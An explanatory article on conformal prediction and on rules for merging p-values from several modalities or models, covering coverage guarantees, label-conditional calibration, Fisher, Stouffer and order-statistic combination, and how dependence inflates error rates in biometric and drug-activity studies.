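# Conformal prediction and p-value combination for uncertainty in multimodal classifiers

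## Conformal p-values and the ways of fusing modalities

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error rate to the output of a classifier, a program that sorts objects into labelled classes. It returns a set of labels instead of a single one. Under a mild assumption about the data, this set contains the true label at least as often as the user specifies, such as 90% or 99% of the time, whichever classifier is used. Researchers have applied the method to multimodal classification, in which several kinds of input, called modalities, describe the same object. Examples are an image and a sound recording, or a patient's scan and blood results.

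A chip maker may want to know whether a circuit contains a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to the design. One model uses a graph of how the circuit's parts connect, and another uses a table of features computed from the same circuit. The system has to answer "clean" or "infected", or send the circuit to an engineer. If the graph model gives "clean" a probability of 0.97 and the table model gives "infected" 0.60, the chip maker could average the two or side with the graph model because its probability is higher. Either way, the chip maker assumes that 0.97 means "right 97 times in 100" and that a probability means the same thing in both models.

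A neural network's scores need not match how often its predictions are right. The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax, converts any raw outputs, good or bad, into positive numbers that add up to one, so they always look like probabilities. Training then pushes up the number on the correct label for the training examples. A large network can drive those numbers close to 1 partly by memorising, so a score of 0.97 is a poor guide to how often such a prediction is wrong on a new circuit. Two models trained on different inputs can also be overconfident by different amounts. These problems can be addressed by checking the model on labelled examples that it never trained on. Conformal prediction does this, but it uses those examples only to rank a new example's score against theirs, which requires very few assumptions.

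### From a score to a p-value

The version in common use is split conformal prediction. (The original version, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate label of every new object, which is hopeless for a large network.) Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure in general form. For a classifier it comes to this:

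1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts. Train the classifier on one part and keep the other, the calibration set of n examples, out of training altogether.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that grows as a candidate label fits an input worse. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.
3. Score every calibration example with its true label. This yields n numbers.
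4. For a new object, take each candidate label y in turn, compute its score, and count the calibration scores that are at least as large. The conformal p-value of the label is p(y) = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
5. Pick an error level α, such as 0.05, and keep every label whose p-value exceeds α. These labels form the prediction set.

The 1 added to the numerator and the denominator counts the new object itself. A small p-value means that hardly any calibration examples fit their true labels as badly as the new object fits the candidate label.

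In an invented example, the nine calibration scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.21, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.72. The classifier gives a new circuit a probability of 0.70 for "clean" and 0.30 for "infected". The score of "clean" is 0.30. Three calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is (1 + 3) / 10 = 0.4. The score of "infected" is 0.70, and only one calibration score is at least that large, so its p-value is 0.2. At an error level of 10%, both labels are in the set. At 20%, only "clean" remains, because 0.2 does not exceed 0.2. At 40%, the set is empty.

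The prediction set can also be found without computing p-values, by sorting the calibration scores, taking the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and keeping every label that scores no higher. In the example at 20%, this is the eighth smallest score, 0.48, which includes "clean" and excludes "infected". Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the same set. But this shortcut only determines whether each label is included at one error level, whereas the p-value gives each label a grade, which makes it useful for comparing one modality with another.

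How many examples to hold back for calibration is a matter of judgement. Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, trained on two thirds of the available examples and calibrated on the rest, which he calls the most standard proportion. A smaller calibration set makes the results vary more from one random split to the next, but a larger one leaves fewer examples for training, and the resulting weaker classifier rules out fewer labels.

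### Why the error rate holds

The proof considers the score that the new object would get with its true label. The same fixed function produces this score and the n calibration scores, each from an example and its true label. If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking.

The true label's p-value is at most α only when its score is among the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ largest, which happens with probability at most α(n + 1) / (n + 1) = α. A p-value with this property is called valid. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives this argument and calls the result well known. The prediction set excludes the true label only when that label's p-value is at most α, so the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the true label, is at least 1 − α.

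In the nine-score example, the true label's p-value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0, as long as no two scores tie. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make the method more cautious. Without ties, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

The coverage proof does not depend on the classifier's quality. Quality affects the p-values of false labels, which the proof does not address. A good classifier gives false labels large scores and hence tiny p-values, so the prediction sets are small, a property statisticians call efficiency. A classifier that guesses at random also keeps its coverage, but its sets contain nearly every label.

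The argument uses exchangeability only to show that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Examples are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this condition, and so do some sequences that are far from independent. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, gives the example of a random shuffle of the numbers from 1 to N, which is exchangeable even though no number can appear twice. A change in the distribution between calibration and use breaks the assumption. A new foundry, a recalibrated sensor or an attacker who has studied the detector can each make circuits score systematically higher than the calibration circuits did, and the ranking argument then fails.

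The user can also break exchangeability by mishandling the calibration set. If the classifier was trained on those examples, it has probably overfitted to them, so their scores are too small and an ordinary new object looks unusual by comparison. A subtler mistake matters more to anyone choosing among several models. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why coverage is no longer guaranteed if one builds a prediction set from each of two models and then reports the set from whichever model did better on the calibration examples. The choice depends on the calibration examples but not on the new one, so the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable. Choosing the better modality in this way has the same flaw.

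This attention to exchangeability goes back to Vladimir Vovk's work in Moscow. He became a student of the probabilist Andrei Kolmogorov in 1980 and studied how finite exchangeable sequences differ from independent ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces the nonconformity score to ideas from that period about measuring how far a sequence is from looking random. In the summer of 1996, at Royal Holloway, University of London, Vovk began talking with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik, who was then working on support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary is determined by a few critical training examples.

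Their first paper appeared in 1998. Vovk describes it as a primitive form of the method that scored those critical examples 1 and all others 0, and handled only two classes. The general method followed in 1999, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the split version in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005, and a second edition came out in December 2022.

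### Rare classes and label-conditional calibration

With n calibration examples, a conformal p-value cannot go below 1/(n + 1), since the count in the numerator starts at 1. Vovk calls this the "fundamental limitation of conformal prediction". With nine examples the minimum is 0.1, so the prediction set cannot exclude any label at an error level of 5%. Rejecting a label takes at least 19 examples at 5% and 99 at 1%.

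With a large pooled calibration set, the floor hardly matters, but errors can concentrate in the minority class. If 50 of every 1,000 circuits are infected, a predictor that includes "clean" for every clean circuit and omits "infected" for every infected one has 95% coverage but misses every Trojan. Real predictors are rarely this bad, but Toccaceli and Gammerman (2018), in *Combination of inductive mondrian conformal predictors*, report that errors fall disproportionately on the minority classes when the overall rate is on target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, raises the same problem for groups of people. If a predictor errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, a quoted error rate of 5% is wrong for both groups.

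Label-conditional calibration repairs this by ranking within classes. To test the label "infected", compare the new score only with the calibration circuits that really were infected:

p(y) = (1 + number of class-y calibration scores at least as large as the score of y) / (n_y + 1),

where n_y counts the calibration examples of class y. The proof carries over almost word for word. Once we fix which examples belong to a class, the members of that class are still exchangeable among themselves, so the true label's score has a uniform rank within its own class, and coverage is at least 1 − α for each class separately. The class proportions drop out of the argument. If Trojans become more common next year while each kind of circuit goes on looking the same, the guarantee stands.

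The same method works for any grouping that the user fixes in advance, by label, by a feature of the object or by both. This general form is called Mondrian conformal prediction. According to *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, Vovk and colleagues introduced it in 2003 and named it after the painter Piet Mondrian. It also lets each class have its own error level. Vovk's example is spam filtering, where losing a genuine email does more harm than letting spam through. In Trojan detection, missing an infected circuit does more harm than flagging a clean one, so a user might tolerate 10% errors on clean circuits but only 2% on infected ones.

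The smallest possible p-value now depends on n_y, the number of calibration examples in the class. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, put the requirement at 1/α − 1 or more calibration examples in every class. With nine known Trojans in the calibration set, the p-value for "infected" can never be below 0.1, so at the 5% level every circuit's prediction set includes "infected" and none can contain "clean" alone. A better classifier or a second modality does not help, because neither adds Trojans to the calibration set.

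### A single label with two numbers attached

When the user needs a single label, the forced prediction is the label with the largest p-value. Its credibility is that p-value, and its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. In the nine-score example, the forced prediction is "clean", with credibility 0.4 and confidence 0.8.

In terms of prediction sets, confidence is the highest level 1 − α at which the set contains at most one label, and credibility is the error level α at which the set becomes empty. With two classes, the pair carries the same information as the two p-values, but with more classes it omits all but the two largest p-values.

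Reading confidence without credibility is a mistake. Suppose a circuit has p-values of 0.02 for "clean" and 0.01 for "infected". Confidence in "clean" is 0.99, but the credibility of 0.02 shows that the circuit resembles neither class. Only about one true label in fifty would fit so badly. More likely, the circuit is unlike anything in the calibration set, so a forced label would be of little use.

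Credibility is useful mainly when it is very small, and it is not the probability that a prediction is right. Vovk trained a classifier on a standard collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, and over eight random splits found an average confidence of 99.21% and an average credibility of 50.69%. That credibility is consistent with a good classifier. When a classifier separates the classes well, the largest p-value is nearly always the one for the true label, and that p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of about one half.

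### What coverage leaves open

The 90% in "90% coverage" is an average over both the objects that might arrive and the calibration sets the user might have collected. Neither average is quite what a person looking at one circuit wants.

Someone who calibrates once and then uses the system for a year relies on a single draw of the calibration set. If the examples are independent draws from one source and the scores do not tie, the long-run coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution around the target, with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) for n calibration examples. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 99 examples, so a true coverage of 87% is not unusual. With 999 examples, it is just under 1 point. This calculation requires independence, not just exchangeability.

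Vovk gives a simple correction for users who want the error rate to be no more than α with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets. They run the procedure at α minus the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a user who wants at most 10% errors has to run the procedure at 6.1%.

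The average over objects is harder to avoid. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for this circuit, or at least for every circuit with exactly these measurements. Vovk, adapting a result of Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, considered continuous inputs, where exact repeats do not occur. He proved that any method guaranteeing such coverage for every possible distribution must include each label, however implausible, with probability at least 90%. With 1,000 classes, the average set would hold at least 900 labels, which makes it useless. Whatever the calibration data look like, the labels might behave differently at one precise input that no calibration example hit, so a method that guarantees coverage there must allow for any label. Coverage within a modest number of groups, using Mondrian conformal prediction, is about as far as one can go without assuming more about the data.

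The 90% is how often the procedure's sets contain the true label on average, so a set such as {clean} does not mean that this circuit has a 90% chance of being clean. Coverage can be below 90% among single-label sets, on which a system would act without consulting anyone, because sets containing every label are always correct and raise the average.

### Where fusion happens, and where calibration can enter

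Two modalities can broadly be fused early or late. Early fusion combines the inputs, or features computed from them, before one model classifies the object, for example by appending the table's columns to a numerical summary of the graph. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines their outputs. An early-fusion model can learn interactions between modalities, such as a feature value that is suspicious only alongside a certain wiring pattern. Late-fusion models can't learn these interactions, but the user can train, inspect or replace each one separately.

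Conformal prediction can enter at four points, and the proof behaves differently at each.

The simplest option is to apply conformal prediction after fusion. Whether fusion is early or late, the system produces one probability for each label, and the user computes and calibrates one score as if there were only one modality. The guarantee still holds because the proof allows any fixed score function. The user must fix the fusion weights before using the calibration set, and must fuse the calibration examples the same way as new objects. Fermanian and colleagues describe a violation of the second condition in plant identification, where users may submit several photographs of one plant. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the photographs and then naively applying conformal prediction to the averages badly disrupts exchangeability, and in their tests the prediction sets were too large to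 be practical.

A user can also compute a nonconformity score for each modality and merge the scores, by a weighted sum or by taking the larger, before calibrating the result. Each score is a fixed function, so the merged score is too, and the proof still holds. In practice, differences in scale can cause problems. If the graph model's scores lie between 0 and 0.05 while the table model's range from 0 to 0.9, the table model's scores largely determine the plain sum. Coverage still holds, but most of the benefit of a second modality is lost.

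Merging p-values avoids the problem of scale, because ranking has already put the modalities on a common one. Vovk remarks that calibration translates scores into "a probability-type scale", and a p-value of 0.03 from the graph carries the same error guarantee as a p-value of 0.03 from the table, whatever the raw scores were. Each modality can also use its own calibration set, which helps when many circuits have a feature table and only a few have a usable graph. However, merging two valid p-values does not always produce a valid one. Both describe the same object, so they tend to be low together, and a merging function that treats them as independent can overstate the evidence. Toccaceli and Gammerman, who merged p-values from different algorithms applied to the same object, treat this loss of validity as the central problem and use a further set of labelled examples to recover it.

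The last possibility is to let each modality produce its own prediction set and then merge the sets. This discards the most information, because at the 5% level a label with a p-value of 0.06 is included just like one with a p-value of 0.90. Merging can also lower coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if several sets each have coverage 1 − α, the labels that appear in more than half of them form a set with coverage of at least 1 − 2α. With two modalities, a label must appear in both sets, so the merged set is their intersection, and two 90% sets can yield an 80% one. Coverage can come close to this bound if the second set is built from the negative of the first set's score, because the two sets then err on different objects.

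Recalibration can restore the lost coverage. The user adjusts the level of the individual sets on fresh labelled examples until the merged set misses the true label at a rate slightly below α. Coverage is then at least 1 − α again. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this procedure is an instance of split conformal prediction.

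## Recognising a person from several modalities: the classical combination rules

A system can recognise people by face, voice or the way they move, and any of these modalities can fail. *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition* (2025) lists the usual causes as a covered face, poor light, background noise and too little speech. Early fusion, which joins all the features into one input, often struggles in these conditions. Late fusion also has a long history in the field. In *On the Use of Speech and Face Information for Identity Verification*, Sanderson and Paliwal (2004) compared several ways of accepting or rejecting a claimed identity from speech and face on one common database. With clean audio, most of the methods that do not adapt to recording conditions performed about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one of them, though a user might still care which one's confidence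 scores are reliable.

Vineeth Balasubramanian's doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, *Conformal Predictions in Multimedia Pattern Recognition*, studied statistical ways to combine p-values from several classifiers. Balasubramanian, Shayok Chakraborty and Sethuraman Panchanathan then published the fusion work as a journal article, online in 2013 and in print in 2015. They tried the methods on recognising people from multiple modalities and on estimating head direction from several image features.

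The method treats each data source as a separate test of the same hypothesis, such as "the person in this recording is Ana". A merging function combines the sources' p-values into one, which determines whether Ana stays in the prediction set. The system repeats this for every person it can recognise.

### What a single source contributes

The group's other papers show how it obtained p-values. In *Multiple Kernel Learning for Efficient Conformal Predictions*, Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan describe a nonconformity score based on nearest neighbours. To test whether a new recording is of Ana, one adds up its distances to the k closest recordings of her and divides by the sum of its distances to the k closest recordings of anybody else. If Ana's three nearest recordings lie at distances 2, 3 and 4, and the three nearest of other people at 5, 6 and 7, the score is 9/18 = 0.5. A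 score above 1 would mean that the new recording lies closer to other people's recordings than to Ana's. The ratio has no units, which suits fusion because distances between faces and distances between voices are not on a common scale.

The group used full conformal prediction, which is affordable with nearest neighbours because there is no network to retrain.

The same paper used a single source, the records of 2,312 heart patients, to predict complications in the year after a stent procedure. With k = 3, the predictor returned both labels for 181 of 578 test patients at 95% confidence, and for 522 at 99%. A better distance, learned from a mixture of polynomial kernels (functions that measure how similar two patients are), cut these numbers to 141 and 461. At 99% confidence, the prediction was therefore still uninformative for about four in five patients. Adding a different kind of evidence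 is another way to shrink such sets, but it requires a rule for combining the sources.

### Five rules for two p-values

Suppose the label "Ana" has a p-value of 0.04 from the face and 0.20 from the voice. At an error level of 5%, the face alone excludes Ana but the voice alone does not.

Merging the two p-values requires knowing how rarely both would be this low if the person were Ana. Each p-value of the true label is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, apart from small steps due to the finite calibration set. If the two are also independent, the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. The classical rules differ only in the shape of the region they define in this square, which contains the corner where both p-values are 0 and has the observed pair on its edge. The merged p-value is the area of that region.

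Fisher's rule, from 1932, multiplies the p-values. The product is t = 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, and the region contains every pair whose product is at most 0.008. Its area has two parts. When the face p-value is below t, any voice p-value qualifies, which gives a strip of area t. For a larger face p-value x, the voice p-value must be at most t/x, and integrating this from t to 1 gives t × (−ln t). The merged p-value is therefore t(1 − ln t) = 0.008 × 5.83 ≈ 0.047, so the rule narrowly excludes Ana at 5%. Reporting 0.008 as the p-value would be a serious mistake, because the product of two uniform numbers is often small.

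With k modalities, the area becomes

t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

*CODiT* (2022), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs in time-series data, merges the outputs of several conformal predictors with this formula. Fisher himself used logarithms. If p is uniform, −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Adding independent chi-squared variables gives another chi-squared variable, whose degrees of freedom are the sum of theirs, so −2 times the sum of the logarithms of k independent p-values has 2k degrees of freedom. In the example this statistic is 9.66, just above the 5% cutoff of 9.49 for 4 degrees of freedom.

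Stouffer's rule, which the journal article calls the standard normal function, turns each p-value p into a z-score, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Toccaceli and Gammerman set out the steps in *Combination of CP for Classification*. The face's p-value of 0.04 becomes 1.75 and the voice's 0.20 becomes 0.84. A sum of k independent standard normal variables is normal with variance k, so the rule divides the sum of the z-scores by √k. Here that gives 2.59/√2 = 1.83, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.033. This rule also excludes Ana at the 5% level.

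The other three rules need less machinery:

- The minimum of k independent uniform numbers is above m only if all of them are, which has probability (1 − m)^k. The merged p-value is 1 − (1 − m)^k. In the example it is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.078, so Ana stays in the set.
- The maximum is at most M only if all k numbers are, so the merged p-value is M^k. Here it is 0.20² = 0.04.
- For the mean, one works with the sum s. As long as s is at most 1, the merged p-value is s^k/k!. With s = 0.24, it is 0.24²/2 ≈ 0.029. Larger sums need further terms in the formula.

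The same pair of p-values thus yields anything from 0.029 to 0.078. Other pairs spread the rules much further apart:

| Face, voice | Fisher | Stouffer | Minimum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.10, 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.001, 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the face clearly does not belong to Ana, but the voice fits well enough, perhaps because noise has made all voices sound alike. The combined result reflects the strong evidence from the face under Fisher's rule and the minimum, but not under the maximum or the mean. In the middle row, neither modality is conclusive, and the maximum and the mean do best because they give more weight to agreement between the two.

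Stouffer's rule gives nearly the same answer in all three rows, but a very high p-value can cancel a very low one. If the voice's p-value in the bottom row were 0.99 instead of 0.70, Stouffer's result would rise to 0.29, whereas Fisher's would rise only to 0.008. A conformal p-value equals 1 when the new object's score is smaller than every calibration score. If this happens for the voice, its z-score is minus infinity, and Stouffer's rule keeps Ana no matter what the face looks like. Anyone using the rule on conformal p-values has to decide how to handle this case.

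Under independence, all five rules exclude the true label with probability at most α, so the choice of rule matters only for the false labels. If a system can recognise 200 people and each wrong name stays in the prediction set with probability 3%, the average set contains about six wrong names. Toccaceli and Gammerman's survey of the statistical literature reports that no single rule is best in all applications, although Fisher's is optimal in one sense among methods for independent tests as the amount of data grows. The user must pick a rule before seeing the p-values. Taking the lowest result from the five rules for each recording amounts to using the union of their rejection regions, which has a larger area than any one of them.

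### Quantile and order-statistic methods

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules follow a common recipe, which Toccaceli and Gammerman call a quantile method:

1. Choose a probability distribution with cumulative distribution function F.
2. Replace each p-value p by F⁻¹(p), the point below which the distribution has probability p.
3. Add up the transformed values.
4. Look up how likely a sum of k independent draws from the distribution is to be that low or lower. This probability is the merged p-value.

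The recipe gives Stouffer's rule when F is the normal distribution, and Fisher's rule when F(x) = e^x for negative x, since the inverse is then ln p. Any distribution works in principle, but it helps to choose one for which the distribution of the sum is easy to compute.

The recipe can also include weights. *Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions* (2020) writes it as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢF⁻¹(pᵢ), and credits earlier work with showing that this form generates most of the classical rules. The weighted version of Stouffer's rule multiplies each z-score by its weight, adds the results and divides by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Giving the face twice the weight of the voice would lower the example's combined p-value from 0.033 to 0.026, and giving the voice twice the weight of the face would raise it to 0.062. The weights can therefore determine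 whether Ana is in the set, and the user has to fix them in advance.

Order-statistic methods take the smallest, the second smallest or the largest p-value. Toccaceli and Gammerman also put the average in this group. They consider these methods generally inadequate for conformal predictors because they lose validity, an objection that applies to the uncorrected values. With two independent modalities and a 5% error level, the uncorrected minimum excludes the true label 9.75% of the time. The uncorrected maximum excludes it 0.25% of the time and the uncorrected mean 0.5%, so both are safe but leave far too many names in the prediction set. The formulas in the previous section correct all three if the p-values are independent.

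The families also overlap more than their names suggest. If the quantile recipe uses the uniform distribution, it leaves the p-values unchanged and adds them up, which is the corrected mean. *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference* (2021) treats Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, the minimum, the maximum and the sum as special cases of one framework for combining independent sources. Whether a rule is well calibrated depends on whether someone has worked out the distribution of the merged quantity and corrected for it.

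### What Dempster-Shafer fusion lacks

Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan presented their method as an alternative to older theories of information fusion, chiefly Dempster-Shafer theory and possibility theory, which they say do not guarantee calibrated errors. Dempster-Shafer theory is named after Arthur Dempster and Vovk's later co-author Glenn Shafer.

In Dempster-Shafer theory, each source distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of labels. Mass on a set with several labels represents ignorance about which of them is right. Suppose a system must identify someone as Ana, Ben or Carla. The face classifier assigns 0.9 to {Ana} and 0.1 to the set of all three people. The voice classifier assigns 0.6 to {Ben} and 0.4 to the set of all three. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for every pair of sets, one from each source, and assigns each product to the labels that the two sets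 share. {Ana} and {Ben} have no label in common, so the rule discards their product, 0.54, and divides the other products by their sum, 0.46. Ana ends up with 0.78 and Ben with 0.13, while 0.09 stays on the set of all three.

The calculation uses no labelled examples, so an answer scored 0.78 may not be right 78% of the time. The result is worse when the sources strongly disagree. If the face gives Ana 0.99 and Carla 0.01, and the voice gives Ben 0.99 and Carla 0.01, the rule discards everything except the tiny product for Carla and rescales it to 1, although both sources gave her only 0.01.

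Merged p-values behave differently when the sources conflict. Suppose Ana has p-values of 0.6 from the face and 0.01 from the voice, Ben has the reverse, and Carla has 0.02 from both. Fisher's rule gives Ana and Ben 0.037 each and Carla 0.004. All three are below 0.05, so the prediction set at the 5% level is empty. The low credibility of 0.037 is a sign that something is wrong with the recording or that the person is a stranger.

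The criticism applies to Dempster-Shafer fusion used by itself. A user could take one minus the fused mass of a label as a nonconformity score and rank it against calibration examples, as with any other fused output. The guarantee would then hold even if the sources were dependent, although Dempster's rule assumes they are independent. Carla's false certainty would still make the score poor and the prediction sets large.

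### The calibration results and the assumption behind them

To test calibration, one runs a predictor at many error levels and counts how often its set misses the true label. At a level of 10%, the set should miss about 10% of the time. A miss rate of 15% violates the guarantee, while a rate of 2% satisfies it but with sets that are larger than necessary. Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan found that quantile methods gave the most valid calibration across person recognition and head pose. They single out the standard normal function and a method called non-conformity aggregation, and conclude that such methods can extend conformal prediction to information fusion.

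The name "non-conformity aggregation" suggests merging the scores before ranking them. The merged calibration scores then reflect how often a poor face match and a poor voice match occur together. If they often do, more of these scores are large and the p-value rises, with no need to model the dependence between the two matches. Toccaceli and Gammerman note that the article also described a recalibration of merged p-values similar to their own, which relies on the same principle.

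The two methods that the article singles out probably succeed for different reasons. An aggregated score needs only exchangeability. The standard normal function needs the true label's p-values to be independent, so its good calibration on these two tasks may not carry over to others.

Assuming independence can also exclude a name that neither modality could exclude alone. With label-conditional calibration on nine recordings per person, no p-value from the face or the voice alone can fall below 0.1. Stouffer's rule combines two values of 0.1 into 0.035, which excludes the name at the 5% level. The whole gain comes from assuming that a bad face match and a bad voice match coincide only by chance. An aggregated score, ranked once against the same nine recordings, still cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

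The independence assumption is at least defensible for a face and a voice, since poor light does not affect a microphone. But someone who turns away from the device or stands too far from it degrades both recordings, and a person with a cold may look and sound unlike the stored examples. Biometrics researchers have built test data from "chimeric" users, pairing one person's face with another person's voice on the assumption that the traits are independent. Good calibration on such data would be weak evidence of good calibration on real people, because the pairing removes any dependence between a person's face and voice.

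The independence assumption is less plausible for head pose, because the features all come from the same photograph and a blurred image is likely to mislead all the models at once. Balasubramanian, Panchanathan and Chakraborty (2008), in *Multiple Cue Integration in Transductive Confidence Machines for Head Pose Classification*, had already merged the results of several image cues into one p-value on FERET, a widely used collection of face images. They treated the pose as a class, whereas the later article treats it as a number, which makes the task regression. Each feature's model still gives a p-value to every candidate angle. A combination rule merges the p-values at each angle, and the prediction set contains the angles whose merged value exceeds α. If one model predicts 20 degrees and another 28, the angles between them fit both models fairly well and stay in the set, while 40 degrees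 fits neither and is left out.

Merged p-values can still be useful in active learning, where a system chooses the examples that a human should label, even if a merged value of 0.05 does not mean exactly 5%. This is because the choice depends on how p-values compare with each other. *Generalized Query by Transduction for Online Active Learning* (Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan, 2009) used p-values to choose examples and needed markedly fewer labels than other online methods on several standard datasets. The paper also tested the approach on face recognition in videos from the VidTIMIT collection. *Active Learning* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to several classifiers and to information fusion.

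Dependence between modalities can raise a prediction set's error rate above its nominal level. If the face and the voice always returned the same p-value, a nominal 5% error rate would become 9.3% under Fisher's rule and 12.2% under Stouffer's. Real modalities fall somewhere between that extreme and independence. *On the Calibration of Aggregated Conformal Predictors* (Linusson, Norinder and colleagues, 2017) explains why combined conformal predictors are not automatically valid, and Vovk found Fisher's rule badly miscalibrated on p-values computed from different parts of one dataset.

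## Predicting drug activity with three models: what dependence does to a combined p-value

Early in drug discovery, a company wants to know which of several hundred thousand compounds affect a particular protein. Laboratory tests are expensive, so it trains classifiers on the compounds it has already tested and uses their predictions to choose the next batch. Paolo Toccaceli and Alexander Gammerman worked on this problem in ExCAPE, an EU project whose table of 985,958 compounds and 807 proteins was about 90% blank. The project's groups used different types of model to fill in the blanks, and the models' outputs were on different scales.

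Toccaceli and Gammerman (2017), in *Combination of Conformal Predictors for Classification*, proposed converting each model's output into conformal p-values and merging them, and tested this on 138,437 compounds. When they merged the p-values of a neural network and a support vector machine, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.0% of compounds at a 1% error level and for 8.3% at a 5% level. Their later article (online 2018, print 2019) used more than three times as many compounds and tested ways to bring the error rate back down.

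### One molecule, three models

The later study covers 468,798 compounds with laboratory results for the protein IDH1. Each compound has 639,253 features that describe its structure, nearly all of them zero. Toccaceli and Gammerman split the data at random 50 times, each time using 200,000 compounds for training, 100,000 for calibration and 168,798 for testing. Of the test compounds, 2,194 (1.3%) were active. The splits kept this proportion constant, so each calibration set had about 1,300 active compounds.

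They trained three models: a linear support vector machine, boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it) and a nearest-neighbour method that used the same ratio of distances as Balasubramanian's group. They calibrated each model separately for the labels "active" and "inactive", so every compound had six p-values, three for each label.

The three models all read the same features, so this is not a multimodal system. The statistical problem is still the same, because the error rate of a merged p-value depends only on how the true label's p-values vary together, whether they come from three algorithms or three sensors. But models that read the same features probably make more of their mistakes together than a face model and a voice model do, so this is a fairly harsh test of the classical rules. It is also a poor test of how much fusion can gain, since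 a second sensor can supply information that no algorithm could extract from the first.

### Why the p-values fall together

The p-values are dependent mainly because they describe the same compound. An active molecule that looks nothing like the other active ones will fit the label "active" badly in any model. The models also train on the same examples, including any laboratory errors, and can learn the same mistakes from them. Giving each model its own calibration set would not remove either source of dependence.

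Sharing a calibration set also adds some dependence. If the set happens to contain unusually few hard-to-predict compounds, every model will rank a new compound as stranger than it should. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in a different task, where one model checks many new objects for outliers. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, they proved that the p-values of any two ordinary objects have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2) when they share a calibration set of n examples.

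Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of two new objects are independent, so any correlation between them comes from the shared calibration scores. With n calibration scores, the average p-value that a calibration set produces has variance n/(12(n + 1)²), and a single p-value has variance n(n + 2)/(12(n + 1)²). The correlation is the ratio of the two, 1/(n + 2). For several models and one compound, the same calculation gives an upper limit on what the shared calibration set can add to the correlation. With 1,300 active calibration compounds, that limit is below 0.001.

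In one run, Toccaceli and Gammerman found that correlations between the models' p-values ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 for "inactive" and from 0.36 to 0.78 for "active". The shared calibration set can explain almost none of this correlation.

Tiny correlations matter when someone merges many p-values. Bates and colleagues considered applying Fisher's rule to a whole batch of new objects to test whether it contains any outliers. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal error rate of 5% approaches 20.5% as both grow. That is an average over calibration sets, and for the worst tenth of them the error rate is at least 71.7%. This is a concern when merging evidence over thousands of compounds, but not when merging three p-values per compound.

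### The damage to the error rate

The table gives averages over the 50 splits. A compound is undecided if its prediction set contains both labels, and the few empty sets count as errors.

| Rule | Errors at 1% | Undecided at 1% | Errors at 5% | Undecided at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 1.0% | 138,626 | 5.0% | 103,688 |
| Fisher | 3.3% | 111,322 | 9.2% | 71,198 |
| Minimum | 2.2% | 126,761 | 11.2% | 70,674 |
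| Mean | 0.2% | 153,746 | 1.1% | 134,984 |
| Maximum | 0.1% | 158,657 | 0.5% | 145,895 |

Used alone, all three models kept to their allowed error rates, and boosted trees left the fewest compounds undecided. Combining their p-values with Fisher's rule left far fewer compounds undecided, but it made about three times as many errors as allowed at the 1% level and nearly twice as many at 5%.

Fisher's rule would have kept to the 5% and 1% error levels if the p-values had been independent. If the three p-values were always identical, it would err 12.3% of the time at the 5% level and 6.1% at the 1% level. The measured rates lie between these extremes. For two sources, the figure for identical p-values at the 5% level was 9.3%, so the worst-case error rate rises as sources are added.

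The minimum, maximum and mean in the table are uncorrected. With three independent models, the uncorrected minimum would exclude the true label 14.3% of the time at the 5% level. The measured rate is lower, at 11.2%, because the models' errors overlap. According to a footnote in the article, taking the smallest p-value preserves validity, but the article's results contradict this.

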